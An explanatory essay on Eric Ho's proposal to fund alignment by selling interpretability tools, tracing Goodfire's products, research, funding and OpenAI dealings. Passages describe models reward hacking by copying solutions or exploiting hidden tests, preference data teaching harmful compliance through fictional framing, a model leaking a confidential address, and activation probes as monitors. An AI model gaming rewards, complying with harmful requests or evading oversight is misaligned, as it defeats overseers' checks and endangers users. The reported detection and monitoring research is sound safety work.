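# Selling interpretability tools as a for-profit route to AI alignment

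## Eric Ho's 2023 proposal and the argument behind it

Interpretability tools are software for examining what happens inside an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image recognisers. Many researchers hope these tools will help with AI alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when the system is very capable. Donors, universities and the large AI companies have provided much of the funding for this research. In December 2023 the entrepreneur Eric Ho suggested also funding it by selling the tools to customers. Six months later he co-founded Goodfire, which has become the main test of the idea.

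### What the tools look at

Developers train a neural network by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until its outputs are right, without writing out the rules it follows. They can therefore have every number and still not know why the model gave a particular answer. Interpretability is the study of how those numbers produce the outputs, and its "mechanistic" branch looks for the internal causes of an output. Elhage and colleagues, quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), compared this work to trying to recover readable source code from a compiled program.

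Interpretability tools work from a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes an input. Each unit that produces one is called a neuron, and most neurons stand for more than one thing. In a 2024 podcast interview (The Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability Goodfire Lights the Way to AI Safety*), Tom McGrath, an interpretability researcher who became one of Ho's co-founders, gave the example of a neuron in an image model that might respond to both car wheels and cat ears. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts. In another podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Ho described the meaningful units as directions in the space of activations. These directions, called features,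 are patterns in the activations that correspond to concepts a person can name.

For example, suppose a layer has only two neurons. A photo of a car produces the activations (4, 0), a cat produces (4, 3) and a dog produces (0, 5). These three pairs are the features. The first neuron's activation is 4 for both the car and the cat, so distinguishing them requires both numbers. Because three features share two numbers, (4, 3) could mean one cat or a car plus six-tenths of a dog. Researchers resolve such ambiguities with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of as few features as possible from a large dictionary. Here, the result would be the cat, since that explanation uses only one feature. McGrath mentioned a dictionary from the AI company Anthropic with about 34 million entries. Researchers, or a language model working for them, then look at which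 inputs activate each entry and name it.

Once a feature has a name, an engineer can also turn it up or down while the model runs, which is called steering. In a public demonstration in 2024, Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and its chatbot Claude began mentioning the bridge in answers to unrelated questions.

A feature's label is a person's or a model's hypothesis about what a pattern responds to, and it can be wrong even if it fits every example anyone has looked at. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, re-examined an early image-recognition model and argued that a neuron long thought to respond to two unrelated things, cars and cats, was responding to a V shape that both share. If he is right, the neuron had always responded to one thing and people had misread it. The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may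 be easier to understand* (2026) also included sceptics: Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the post little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people so far understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

### The post

Eric Ho had co-founded RippleMatch, which used AI to match job seekers with employers and had raised about $80 million. He left in 2023 because he was worried about catastrophic risk from AI. On 14 December that year, he published *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* on LessWrong, a forum where people concerned about such risks gather. He called the post a brain dump and asked for feedback.

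Besides interpretability software, the list included software for testing language models, red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its failures), audits, monitoring of models in use, test environments and strict guardrails for AI agents, AI-based cybersecurity, and expert data labelling. It also included companies automating work such as recruiters' phone screens, where the product would need safety research.

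In two short paragraphs, Ho proposed selling interpretability software to mechanistic interpretability researchers, who would use it to work much faster, and to companies that needed strong explanations of why their models behaved as they did. He thought regulation might eventually require such explanations. He expected to distribute the software as downloadable packages, probably open source, and to charge enterprises for security, support and services. He warned that it was "quite early" for interpretability research, but he was betting that the field would grow and that many more people would then need access to activations and the techniques for reading them.

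There was little sign of that demand yet. In the same post, Ho gave his impression that the developers of the most capable models then wanted red-teaming, evaluations and data labelling, and he did not list interpretability. The founders' own experience gave some support to the idea of selling to companies, though. RippleMatch, a recruiting company, had been the kind of customer Ho described. Its founding engineer, Dan Balsam, told The Cognitive Revolution that it could not use large language models for certain tasks because it had no way to guarantee that they were free of bias.

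### Why a company

Ho argued that companies could bring more resources to AI safety, though he did not think they were inherently better than charities or regulation. A venture-backed company can grow faster than a non-profit because its budget is not limited by donations, and it can attract people who would never apply to a research charity. More organisations could then work on safety without competing for the same grants. He conceded that any one venture-backed company will probably fail.

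Ho's argument also depended on a market for interpretability tools. By comparison with finance and cybersecurity, he guessed that risk and compliance would eventually take a mid to high single-digit percentage of all spending on AI, and he expected the total to grow with revenue from generative AI. His forecast included audits and monitoring, and he did not estimate interpretability's share, so an interpretability company could earn very little even if the forecast came true. Compliance departments buy whatever satisfies the regulator, and a report may do that without accurately describing the model's internals.

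Ho spends only one sentence on how making money would help with alignment. He wrote that many startups will have to begin with short-term safety concerns, and that this will position them to tackle long-term risks. This seems to me the weakest-supported part of the post. A company that explains loan decisions to a bank gains staff, cash and engineering experience, but it is much less obvious that it gains a way to tell whether a system smarter than its developers is deceiving them.

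Ho attached the conditions that the organisation should make money in ways consistent with its mission, as far as possible, and should incorporate as a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' returns. He allowed that stronger safety-oriented structures might be preferable, but he was writing a month after OpenAI's non-profit board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Ho expected this to make investors wary of unusual governance, and he saw little benefit in such structures for organisations that pose little catastrophic risk themselves.

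His remaining condition concerned capabilities, or what AI systems can do. Ho thought it was hard to advance safety without also making AI more capable, more usable or easier to deploy, so he wanted safety to advance alongside capabilities. He compared this with a world in which only capabilities advance, which makes his proposal look better than it otherwise might. If other companies will advance capabilities nearly as fast anyway, a safety company adds little to capabilities and its safety work is a clear gain. But if its tools let everyone build stronger models sooner, the proposal should be compared with safety research that doesn't have this side effect, and Ho does not make that comparison in his post.

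### Four premises

Ho wrote a list of ideas and never set out a formal argument. Put as one, the case for selling interpretability tools as a route to alignment needs four things to be true:

1. The tools work well enough to be useful.
2. Someone pays for them.
3. The paid work is work that safety needs.
4. The gain to safety outweighs any harm, including the harm of making AI more capable sooner.

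All four have to hold. A company with working tools and paying customers could do well for years without helping alignment at all. This can happen even to a company with good intentions, because it has to survive and each step away from alignment looks sensible at the time. It may build a product to subsidise its research, then find that it needs its best people to work on the product. Or it may set out to study the most capable models, find that only a handful of frontier developers (the companies that train them) could ever be customers, and gradually turn to the thousands of ordinary firms whose models are less dangerous and whose combined budgets are larger.

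The premises are also in tension, because the more useful a tool is for building better models, the more people will pay for it and the more it may speed up capabilities.

### Windfalls and tooling

Two months after Ho's post, on 20 February 2024, Elicit, a company that makes an AI research assistant, published an essay called *Discovering Alignment Windfalls Reduces AI Risk*. An "alignment tax" usually means the extra cost of making a system aligned rather than merely useful. Elicit defined it as an investment that a company expects to help with the alignment of very powerful AI but to hurt its finances over the next three to twelve months. It defined an "alignment windfall" as an investment that the company expects to help with both.

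The argument is that startups work on short feedback loops and pursue the opportunities they can see. As more competitors enter, some of them careless, companies may drop any safety measure that costs money, but they need no persuading to adopt one that makes money. So it is useful to find safety measures that make money and publicize them. Regulation can help by making unsafe approaches more expensive, and public concern can help by making safety a selling point, as it was for Volvo.

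Elicit counted interpretability tools among the windfalls, arguing that a company selling them has an incentive to make their output as truthful and useful as possible. I'm not sure the incentive is that strong. Customers would have less need to buy an explanation they could check independently, and if they can't check it, they may reward one that merely sounds right. The incentive works best when the explanation can be tested in some other way, for instance when an engineer acts on it and sees whether the model's error goes away. Elicit also noted in a footnote that a better understanding of networks could improve capabilities.

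Its disagreement with Ho was about most of the rest of his list. Testing, red-teaming and the like are tooling that sits beside an AI system, Elicit argued, and so they do not connect directly to the process by which the market creates value. It expected them to matter less for that reason. Its preferred example was its own product, which breaks a research question into small steps that people can inspect. Elicit's users stake their reputations on the answers, so the company had no separate team for making the product trustworthy: trustworthiness was what it sold. (A company that finds the best example of its theory in its own product does have an interest in the theory.)

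Elicit did not apply this criticism to interpretability, but part of it applies to Ho's version. Downloadable packages for researchers and explanations for a compliance team are also separate from the system itself. An interpretability company could respond by using its tools to decide how a model is trained. That would strengthen the commercial incentive, but it would also increase the effect on capabilities, which makes the fourth premise harder to defend.

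### Goodfire

Ho and Balsam resigned from RippleMatch within a week of each other. McGrath had founded the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and after leaving he wrote a document with many of the same ideas about an interpretability business. People in the field put the three in touch. They founded Goodfire in June 2024, according to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm. Ho became chief executive, Balsam chief technology officer and McGrath chief scientist.

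Their reasons for choosing a company went slightly beyond those in the post. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that scale was a bottleneck, because training a sparse autoencoder for every layer of a large model takes a lot of computing power, which venture capital could pay for. He and McGrath also wanted the discipline of having customers. McGrath said that one of the great questions about interpretability was what it is good for, and that starting a company was the best way to find out. On this view, revenue is a source of funds and also evidence about the first premise, though it is evidence only that interpretability is useful to paying customers.

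Goodfire closely followed the post in its legal form. It took venture money and was a public benefit corporation by the time Myra Deng, an early employee, announced its first funding round in *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (2024). It was still one in February 2026, when Venture Capital Access Online carried a press release from the company. Ho had imagined open-source packages with paid support, but Goodfire ran its first commercial tool on its own servers and charged by the amount of text processed. It also released some of its sparse autoencoders openly.

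The company's stated mission has also changed. In 2024 Deng described it as advancing humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems to mitigate catastrophic risks. In the 2026 press release, the mission was to "build the next generation of safe and powerful AI" by understanding it. This is consistent with Ho's post, since he had always said that safety should advance alongside capabilities, but a company that helps build powerful AI needs stronger evidence for the fourth premise than one that only studies it.

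It also weakens Ho's reason for doing without stronger governance, which was that such structures add little when an organisation itself poses little catastrophic risk. That description fits a small independent toolmaker reasonably well, but it would fit a division of a frontier developer poorly. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had looked into buying Goodfire. The directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh its public purpose when considering such an offer, but the legal form does not oblige them to refuse.

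## What the products do and how well they work

Goodfire's first commercial product, Ember, let engineers look up a model's features and change them through a programming interface. Goodfire launched it in December 2024 for two of Meta's openly available Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In April 2026 the company introduced Silico, an AI agent that runs interpretability experiments on a customer's own model. Between the two launches, researchers found that the sparse autoencoders behind Ember often did worse than a much simpler method.

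### Ember

Write x for the list of activations in one layer while a model processes one token, which is a word or part of a word. A sparse autoencoder approximates x as a sum:

x ≈ x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature in the dictionary, each fᵢ is a number (zero or above) for how active that feature is, and b is a fixed offset. In the standard design, training minimises

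‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The squared distance penalises an inaccurate copy of x. The sum, weighted by λ, penalises activity, so most of the fᵢ end up at zero.

In the two-neuron layer from the previous section, a car produced (4, 0), a cat (4, 3) and a dog (0, 5). Scaled to length one, the three directions are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). If b is zero, the penalty is 5λ for writing (4, 3) as 5 times the cat direction and 7λ for writing it as 4 times the car direction plus 3 times the dog direction, so the autoencoder represents (4, 3) as a cat.

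As a formula, steering adds a multiple α of one direction to the activations:

x′ = x + αd

Adding 2 times the dog direction to the cat's activations gives (4, 5), and the later layers process the result as if the image had contained a cat and a bit of dog. A negative multiplier α suppresses a feature.

According to Goodfire's documentation, Ember's users could search for features by meaning, compare two sets of examples to find the features that distinguished them, or describe the behaviour they wanted and let the software choose the features. In a 2025 demonstration described by AI Engineer, which runs conferences for software developers, Mark Bissell of Goodfire told a Llama model to keep his email address confidential. The model agreed, then gave out the address as soon as he asked. Ember let him select a word in the reply and see which features had been active there.

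Goodfire's launch announcement included two small tests that the company had run itself. In the first, Goodfire turned up a model's refusal feature whenever it detected a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around safety training. It reported that this made the model drastically more robust without reducing its performance. In the second, a classifier using just three features judged the sentiment of financial text with 75% accuracy. Goodfire gave no accuracy for other methods on the same text, so the result shows that the features carry some information, but not that a customer should prefer them.

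Steering was also finicky. In *Thinking in Silico*, a 2026 Cognitive Revolution interview, Goodfire's Dan Balsam recalled that too little steering in the Ember demo did nothing and too much produced gibberish. He attributed this to many concepts lying along curves. For example, a model arranges the days of the week in something like a circle, so a straight push from Monday towards Friday passes through the middle, which doesn't represent any day. He said following the curve works much better, but the steering formula above only moves in straight lines.

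### The simpler method

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations and estimates whether some property is present. In its most common form, it computes a score

s(x) = w · (x − μ)

and raises an alarm when s exceeds a chosen threshold. Here μ is an average set of activations and w is a direction learned from labelled examples. One way to get w is to subtract the average activations of examples without the property from the average of those with it. For a probe that tells dogs from cats, w is (0, 5) − (4, 3) = (−4, 2), and μ can be the midpoint, (2, 4). A dog then scores 10 and a cat −10.

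Unlike a probe, which finds only what somebody has thought to label, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels, but it is expensive to train. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* reports that, for a first look at the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, the company collected activations from a single layer for 3 billion tokens, about half the length of English Wikipedia. The compressed activations filled about 33 terabytes.

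If the customer already knows what to look for, this expense seems to bring little benefit. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared the two approaches on 113 classification tasks, first choosing the method judged best for each task from a set of ordinary ones, then choosing again with autoencoder-based probes added to the set. An autoencoder-based probe was chosen in 14 tasks, and overall performance fell slightly. Conditions were easy for an ordinary probe, with up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, and the paper does not present the result as surprising.

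Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to a similar view in March 2025 after trying to detect harmful requests, and it cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. That December it set out a "pragmatic" programme, which judges interpretability by whether it helps with concrete tasks. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes the team as writing that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as those of large models acting as agents over long chains of thought. Bissell and Myra Deng of Goodfire acknowledged that autoencoders do worse than plain probes in certain detection tasks, in a podcast summarised in Web Directions' *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*.

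This was awkward for a company selling access to autoencoder features, because a customer that wants to detect leaked personal data or jailbreaks can train a probe on its own model for very little money. Autoencoders are still better for discovery, where nobody knows yet what to label, but discovery is closer to research than to a service that charges by the amount of text.

Goodfire no longer offers Ember. AI Engineer reports that the company deprecated the demo and the programming interface in February 2026. API Evangelist's *Goodfire*, a directory entry scored that October, still lists the interface but also describes the company as consolidating this work into Silico.

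### Silico

Silico began as an internal tool at Goodfire. A user asks a question about a model, and agents plan experiments, run them on Goodfire's computing infrastructure and return results that the user can check down to the code. The agents run on language models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Goodfire advertises Silico for finding out what drives a model's predictions, checking its internals for faults such as undertraining, tracing its failures and improving its behaviour.

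The agents have more tools than Ember did. One is a successor to the sparse autoencoder that gives each feature a short list of numbers instead of a single fᵢ, so one feature can represent all the weekdays arranged in a circle. Another, parameter decomposition, splits up the network's parameters instead of its activations. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that Goodfire had used parameter decomposition, then further training, to remove a model's German while keeping its Dutch.

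He also described how a Goodfire researcher traced an odd answer to its cause. Language models consistently answer yes when asked whether someone who has had four drinks should drive because everyone else has had eight. The researcher found a single neuron whose activation rose with the number of drinks, but not steeply enough. Amplifying it corrected the answer, and the company found no side effects. Balsam nevertheless calls steering "cheating" as a solution because, although it proves that a mechanism matters, the model's training still produced the wrong one.

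The price is $1,000 a month, with half off for the first two months at launch. Balsam said this buys enough credit for five to ten autonomous experiments a week, which works out to roughly $23 to $46 each. Balsam also said Goodfire was not making significant money at that price.

It is hard to say how good the experiments are. Balsam said users consistently tell Goodfire that Silico has better research judgement than other tools, and that he hoped to find ways to measure this. The successes he listed, including models that kept their performance with half their parameters removed, came mostly from a one-day internal hackathon. People outside the company have used it too, and one edited a model's parameters to rescue a training run that had collapsed into always starting with the same token. These results are reasons to try the product, but nobody has yet published a comparison between Silico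 and a general coding agent given the same question and computing budget.

### Tracing behaviour to training data

There is much more detailed evidence for one of the methods Goodfire is building into Silico. After training a language model on a large body of text and on example answers, developers often refine it with preference pairs. Each pair contains two answers to the same prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. The model can then also learn other traits the preferred answers share, such as using emojis or being willing to help with harmful requests.

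In the June 2026 Goodfire paper *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues tried to predict these lessons before training. They worked mainly with Dolci, a set of about 260,000 pairs published by Ai2, a research institute that releases its Olmo models with their training data and intermediate versions.

They ran the pairs through a model that had not yet had preference training and used a sparse autoencoder to record which features were active in each answer. They grouped features that tend to occur together, since single features are often too narrow to describe a behaviour. They also grouped the pairs by topic, ignoring which answer was the preferred one. For each combination of a feature group and a topic group, they then computed

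Δ = (average u inside the topic group) − (average u outside it)

where u measures how much more the features appear in the preferred answer than in the rejected one. The subtraction is there because preferred answers tend to be longer and so activate more features on every topic. A positive Δ predicts that training will strengthen the behaviour on that topic.

The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data and compared its answers before and after training. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed (R² = 0.9). A version of the method aimed at particular kinds of prompt was less accurate (R² = 0.58), partly because some of those kinds make up only about 0.1% of the data. The same autoencoder produced both the predictions and the measurements, so the R² of 0.9 does not show that the features were labeled correctly.

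Ordinary tests did confirm the most important prediction, that preference training would make models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* traces this to preference pairs in which a fictional setting is used to excuse the request. In one, the user asks the model to play a rogue AI in a lawless world and find a drug dealer, and the preferred answer does so. The method also found behaviour that nobody would have thought to test for, which is where an autoencoder has an advantage over a probe. For example, Dolci contains a cluster of prompts for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish, and the preferred answers describe this in vivid detail.

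Fixing the behaviours proved harder than finding them. Bhalla and colleagues tested four remedies:

- removing the responsible data;
- subtracting a penalty from the training reward in proportion to the unwanted feature, r′ = r − λs;
- steering the model during training;
- adding a prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, so that the model attributes the behaviour to the prompt, and then leaving the prompt out in use.

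All four remedies reduced behaviours that the researchers had planted, such as mentioning goblins, though removing individual tokens was less effective against diffuse traits such as overconfidence. The researchers also compared remedies for the loss of safeguards on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Only the reward penalty restored refusals of harmful requests fairly consistently without making the models refuse harmless ones. Prompting gave no consistent improvement, and the researchers dropped it.

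They also tried to remove four narrower behaviours from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model: flattering users who ask nonsensical physics questions, writing the questionable fan fiction, recognising which benchmark a question comes from, and inventing links to resources on sensitive topics. The best remedy reduced all four on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically reliable, and these remained above their earlier level.

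Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* reports a related company test on an older Ai2 model, OLMo 2 7B, in which a probe identified the preference pairs responsible for harmful compliance. Removing those pairs and retraining cut the behaviour by 63%, and swapping their preferred and rejected labels cut it by 78%. Goodfire also found that the probe was more effective than having a language model judge the data and, once trained, cost a tenth as much.

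Ai2's account of the work, published in September 2026, describes Goodfire's experiments but does not repeat them. The closest thing to an outside test, Rosser and Lee's *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, had less encouraging results. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned Olmo 3 on a sample of about 25,000 example answers. They scored each example for its likely contribution to one of seven behaviours, using probes, a language model and other methods, including variants of one of Goodfire's. Then they removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% and retrained. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples told users that their feelings were valid, or something similar, but the model still said this just as often after the highest-scoring 10% were removed. Deleting every bold marker from the training text did not make the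 model use bold in fewer of its answers.

Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned these habits as part of a general assistant persona, which almost any assistant-like training then brings out. Training on coding problems alone produced most of them. Their experiment does not refute Goodfire's, because it tested an earlier stage of training, used example answers instead of preference pairs, and involved a much smaller training run. The two experiments' results also agree on refusal, the one behaviour that Rosser and Lee could reliably filter. So the method may work for the behaviour that matters most to safety teams and fail for many others. In a control experiment with deliberately harmful financial advice mixed into the data, Rosser and Lee's probe reduced misaligned answers from 18.7% to 2.7%, while a language model reading the examples eliminated them. In Goodfire's test,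 the probe had done better than the language model. The probe was much cheaper in both cases.

*Where do LLM values come from*, by other researchers working on the same problem, calls Goodfire's study a good example of predicting the effects of training. Balsam says Goodfire has since reproduced the study on models as large as Kimi K3.

### Probes for reward hacking

Goodfire has also adopted the simpler method. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, such as by finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) examined three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for AI agents. It found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. The count includes cases where models reasoned about hidden tests or copied solutions from memory, so it covers much more than sabotage.

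To build the detector, the researchers subtracted average activations, as described above, using simple synthetic coding examples. The internet text that scored highly along the resulting direction included passages about computers designed to do well only on speed tests and about an AI that cheated by hiding information in an image. Goodfire reports that the probes caught cases missed by a language model reading the agents' written reasoning, and that they generalized well beyond their training data. DeepMind's team had said that most techniques struggle on long agent tasks like these.

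The internet passages are good evidence that the direction is related to cheating. But they only describe cheating, so the probe could presumably also flag a model that is only discussing reward hacking or repairing a faulty test. No outside group has yet published a test of these probes. The outside evidence for probes in general is better. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that nearly every frontier developer uses them as safeguards, with OpenAI as a possible exception.

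Probes are attractive largely because they cost little to run. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds only one multiplication per activation and a sum. Goodfire reported that the activation monitors it presented in October 2026 cost about $185 per million exchanges, compared with about $200,000 for having a language model read them, a difference of more than a thousandfold.

Whether the alarms are useful depends heavily on how common the bad behaviour is. Suppose that a probe catches 90% of bad exchanges and wrongly flags 1% of good ones (round numbers for illustration, not Goodfire's results). In a million exchanges:

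| Share of exchanges that are bad | Bad exchanges caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 92% |

In the top row, which resembles training runs where models cheat half the time, nearly all of the probe's alarms are correct. In the bottom row, which is closer to monitoring ordinary users for a rare and serious act, a person would have to check about eleven false alarms for each true one.

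A language model could do that review. If it read only the 10,890 flagged exchanges in the bottom row, at 20 cents each, the whole system would cost about $2,400 instead of $200,000. The system would still miss the 100 bad exchanges that the probe didn't flag.

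## Who pays, and where customers pull the work

Investors have put a little over $200 million into Goodfire, but the company has not published its revenue. The main public evidence about who pays for interpretability is funding announcements, prices and the names of organisations that have worked with Goodfire.

### Investment and revenue

The venture firm Lightspeed led Goodfire's first round, of $7 million, in August 2024. Deng's announcement presented the coming product as a way to change a model's behaviour with less need for expensive retraining and trial-and-error prompting. In April 2025 Menlo Ventures led a $50 million round that included Anthropic. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability one of the best bets for making neural networks understandable and steerable.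 B Capital led the third round, of $150 million, in February 2026, which valued the company at $1.25 billion, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*.

These sums support Ho's argument that a company can raise amounts that donors rarely offer. They are weaker evidence that anyone wants to buy the product, because investors are paying for a share of revenue they expect later. Anthropic may also have wanted the research done even if Goodfire never makes a profit.

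Software alone has probably brought in little, judging by the prices. Contrary Research reports that Ember cost $0.35 per million tokens for the smaller Llama model and $1.90 for the larger one, with a cap of 50,000 tokens a minute for each organisation. A customer that ran the larger model at the cap all year would have used about 26 billion tokens and paid about $50,000. Silico's listed price is $12,000 a year, so a thousand subscribers would bring in $12 million a year, or about 1% of the company's February valuation.

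Larger sums would have to come from custom work. In its February announcement, Goodfire wrote that it works "deeply and selectively" with teams building high-stakes or frontier systems, and that it was taking on a few partners who wanted custom models. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, the host said Goodfire had a first wave of "blue-chip customers", and that a couple of them had discovered the company through his podcast. He didn't say how large their contracts were.

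Custom work can pay well, but each new customer needs researchers' time. That makes it harder to grow quickly, which was Ho's original reason for choosing a company. Silico may be a way around the problem, since its agents do some of the work that Goodfire's researchers would otherwise do for each customer.

### What the customers wanted

Goodfire calls many of these organisations partners, which leaves open whether they paid. Their projects fall into language-model work, science and monitoring.

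Ember's early partners included the Japanese internet company Rakuten, the red-teaming company Haize Labs and Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers. According to Contrary Research, they used Ember to fine-tune models, improve scientific conclusions and strengthen security. The partners reported higher scores on safety benchmarks and faster audits for personal data, among other benefits, but Contrary Research gives no measurements. Steering lets red-teamers push a model towards harmful behaviour from the inside, instead of searching for a prompt that produces it. Contrary Research also says that several unnamed frontier developers used Ember in their internal evaluations.

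The scientific projects are much better documented. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, built Evo 2, a model that processes DNA from all domains of life. Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders on one of Evo 2's layers and found features for known biological structures, such as the boundaries between the parts of a gene that cells keep in the final RNA and the parts they cut out. Goodfire had not trained the autoencoders to look for these structures.

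Goodfire also worked for Prima Mente, a healthcare company that SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) describes as one of Goodfire's first customers. Prima Mente's model looks for signs of Alzheimer's disease in fragments of DNA that circulate outside cells. Goodfire found that the model relied mainly on the length of the fragments. The scientific literature had not covered the diagnostic value of fragment length. Goodfire also names the Mayo Clinic as a partner in medical work, and in August 2025 it announced a partnership with the materials-science organisation Radical AI. It lists Microsoft as a partner but doesn't describe the project.

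Goodfire advertises monitoring for models in use, but the clearest named example is its November 2026 agreement with OpenAI, which covers monitoring training runs.

### Hobbhahn's warning

In a 2023 comment on Ho's post, Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, raised two dangers mentioned alongside the four premises: products that take over the research staff, and the pull towards firms with less dangerous models. He thought that investors, status and growth are more tangible incentives than safety. A drift away from safety would also be hard to reverse, because some investors would have joined only for the product and some employees would only want to ship it. Hobbhahn still considered profitable safety work possible, provided that founders were confident profit and safety would stay compatible under pressure and took money only from people who accepted the mission.

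Another commenter took this to mean that people could do better alignment work if they did not have to worry about profits. The commenter agreed, but wrote that this helps only those with another source of money, and that alignment research was short of funding. *There should be more alignment driven startups*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that investors might provide more money than donors. *Don't default to nonprofit*, from the same forum, questioned whether non-profits are freer to do good work, since they also drift towards whatever their funding rewards. On that view, an interpretability charity would tend to study what its donors find convincing, which may not be what alignment needs most.

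The reply was right about money, at least for Goodfire, which raised its $200 million in about eighteen months. The customer list gives Hobbhahn some support as well. The best-documented projects concern DNA and disease, and researchers can't use a model that processes DNA fragments to test whether their tools can catch a system that deceives its developers.

The scientific work can still produce methods that safety researchers need. Tom McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that Prima Mente's model represents fragment length along a continuous curve, and he compared this with the curves Anthropic's researchers found in a language model. A better way to describe such curves would help with both models. Some of the customers also do safety work, and one was Hobbhahn's own organisation.

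There is little public sign so far that products have crowded out research. Goodfire's study of preference data and its probes for reward hacking both appeared after the $150 million round. But given the prices above, investors have probably paid for most of that research. Hobbhahn's warning was about companies that have to depend on revenue from customers, and Goodfire may not have to yet.

### Whether frontier developers would buy

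Frontier developers are the customers whose models matter most to alignment. In early 2026 Goodfire announced that it would put more effort into using interpretability to guide training, and a critic on LessWrong assumed that frontier developers would be among its main customers. McGrath answered that this was highly unlikely because they are commercially "terrible customers". There are very few of them, and any one would want exclusive rights, so a deal would have to be enormous to be worthwhile. That would give the developer a strong incentive to do the work itself, which it could, since the technology is close to what it already does well. McGrath also expected good techniques to require major changes to how a model is trained, so Goodfire could hardly supply them without revealing how they work.

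McGrath still would not rule out selling to frontier developers. Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools, which he considered almost certainly harmless, or methods for reducing hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). A training technique that met a high standard of safety, if Goodfire ever found one, would do no good unless someone used it on the models that mattered. McGrath admitted he had not yet worked out how that would happen.

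The critic was only partly persuaded. Rewarding a model for doing well on interpretability measurements might require changes only to the last stages of training, which would make it easier to sell than McGrath thought. The critic also could not see where else investors expected the money to come from, and predicted that a frontier developer would use Goodfire's products or partner with it, then buy the company. Others had done well by building machine-learning businesses to sell them to frontier developers.

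The two also disagreed about whether outsiders should trust Goodfire to respond to evidence of risk. The critic objected that Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, some of them secret. McGrath declined to discuss the details but said the company's standard paperwork no longer included such agreements.

### OpenAI's approach

The prediction nearly came true within the year. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The Information reported that Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times during this period, and that OpenAI explored buying it for more than $5 billion, at least four times its February valuation. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* added that the talks covered a possible partnership,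 and that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

This is stronger evidence of demand than anything in the price lists. A frontier developer with a serious safety problem looked to an interpretability company for help and considered paying billions to buy it. But buying the company is different from becoming a customer, and McGrath had said that any frontier developer would want exclusivity. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, Goodfire might have had a large effect on OpenAI's models and very little on other companies' models.

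On 16 November 2026 the two companies announced a more limited arrangement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Goodfire, Apollo Research, the evaluation group METR and the non-profit research lab Transluce. Altman had earlier promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

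Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the systems that oversee them. It will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In exchange, Apollo may explain publicly how these limits affected its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential.

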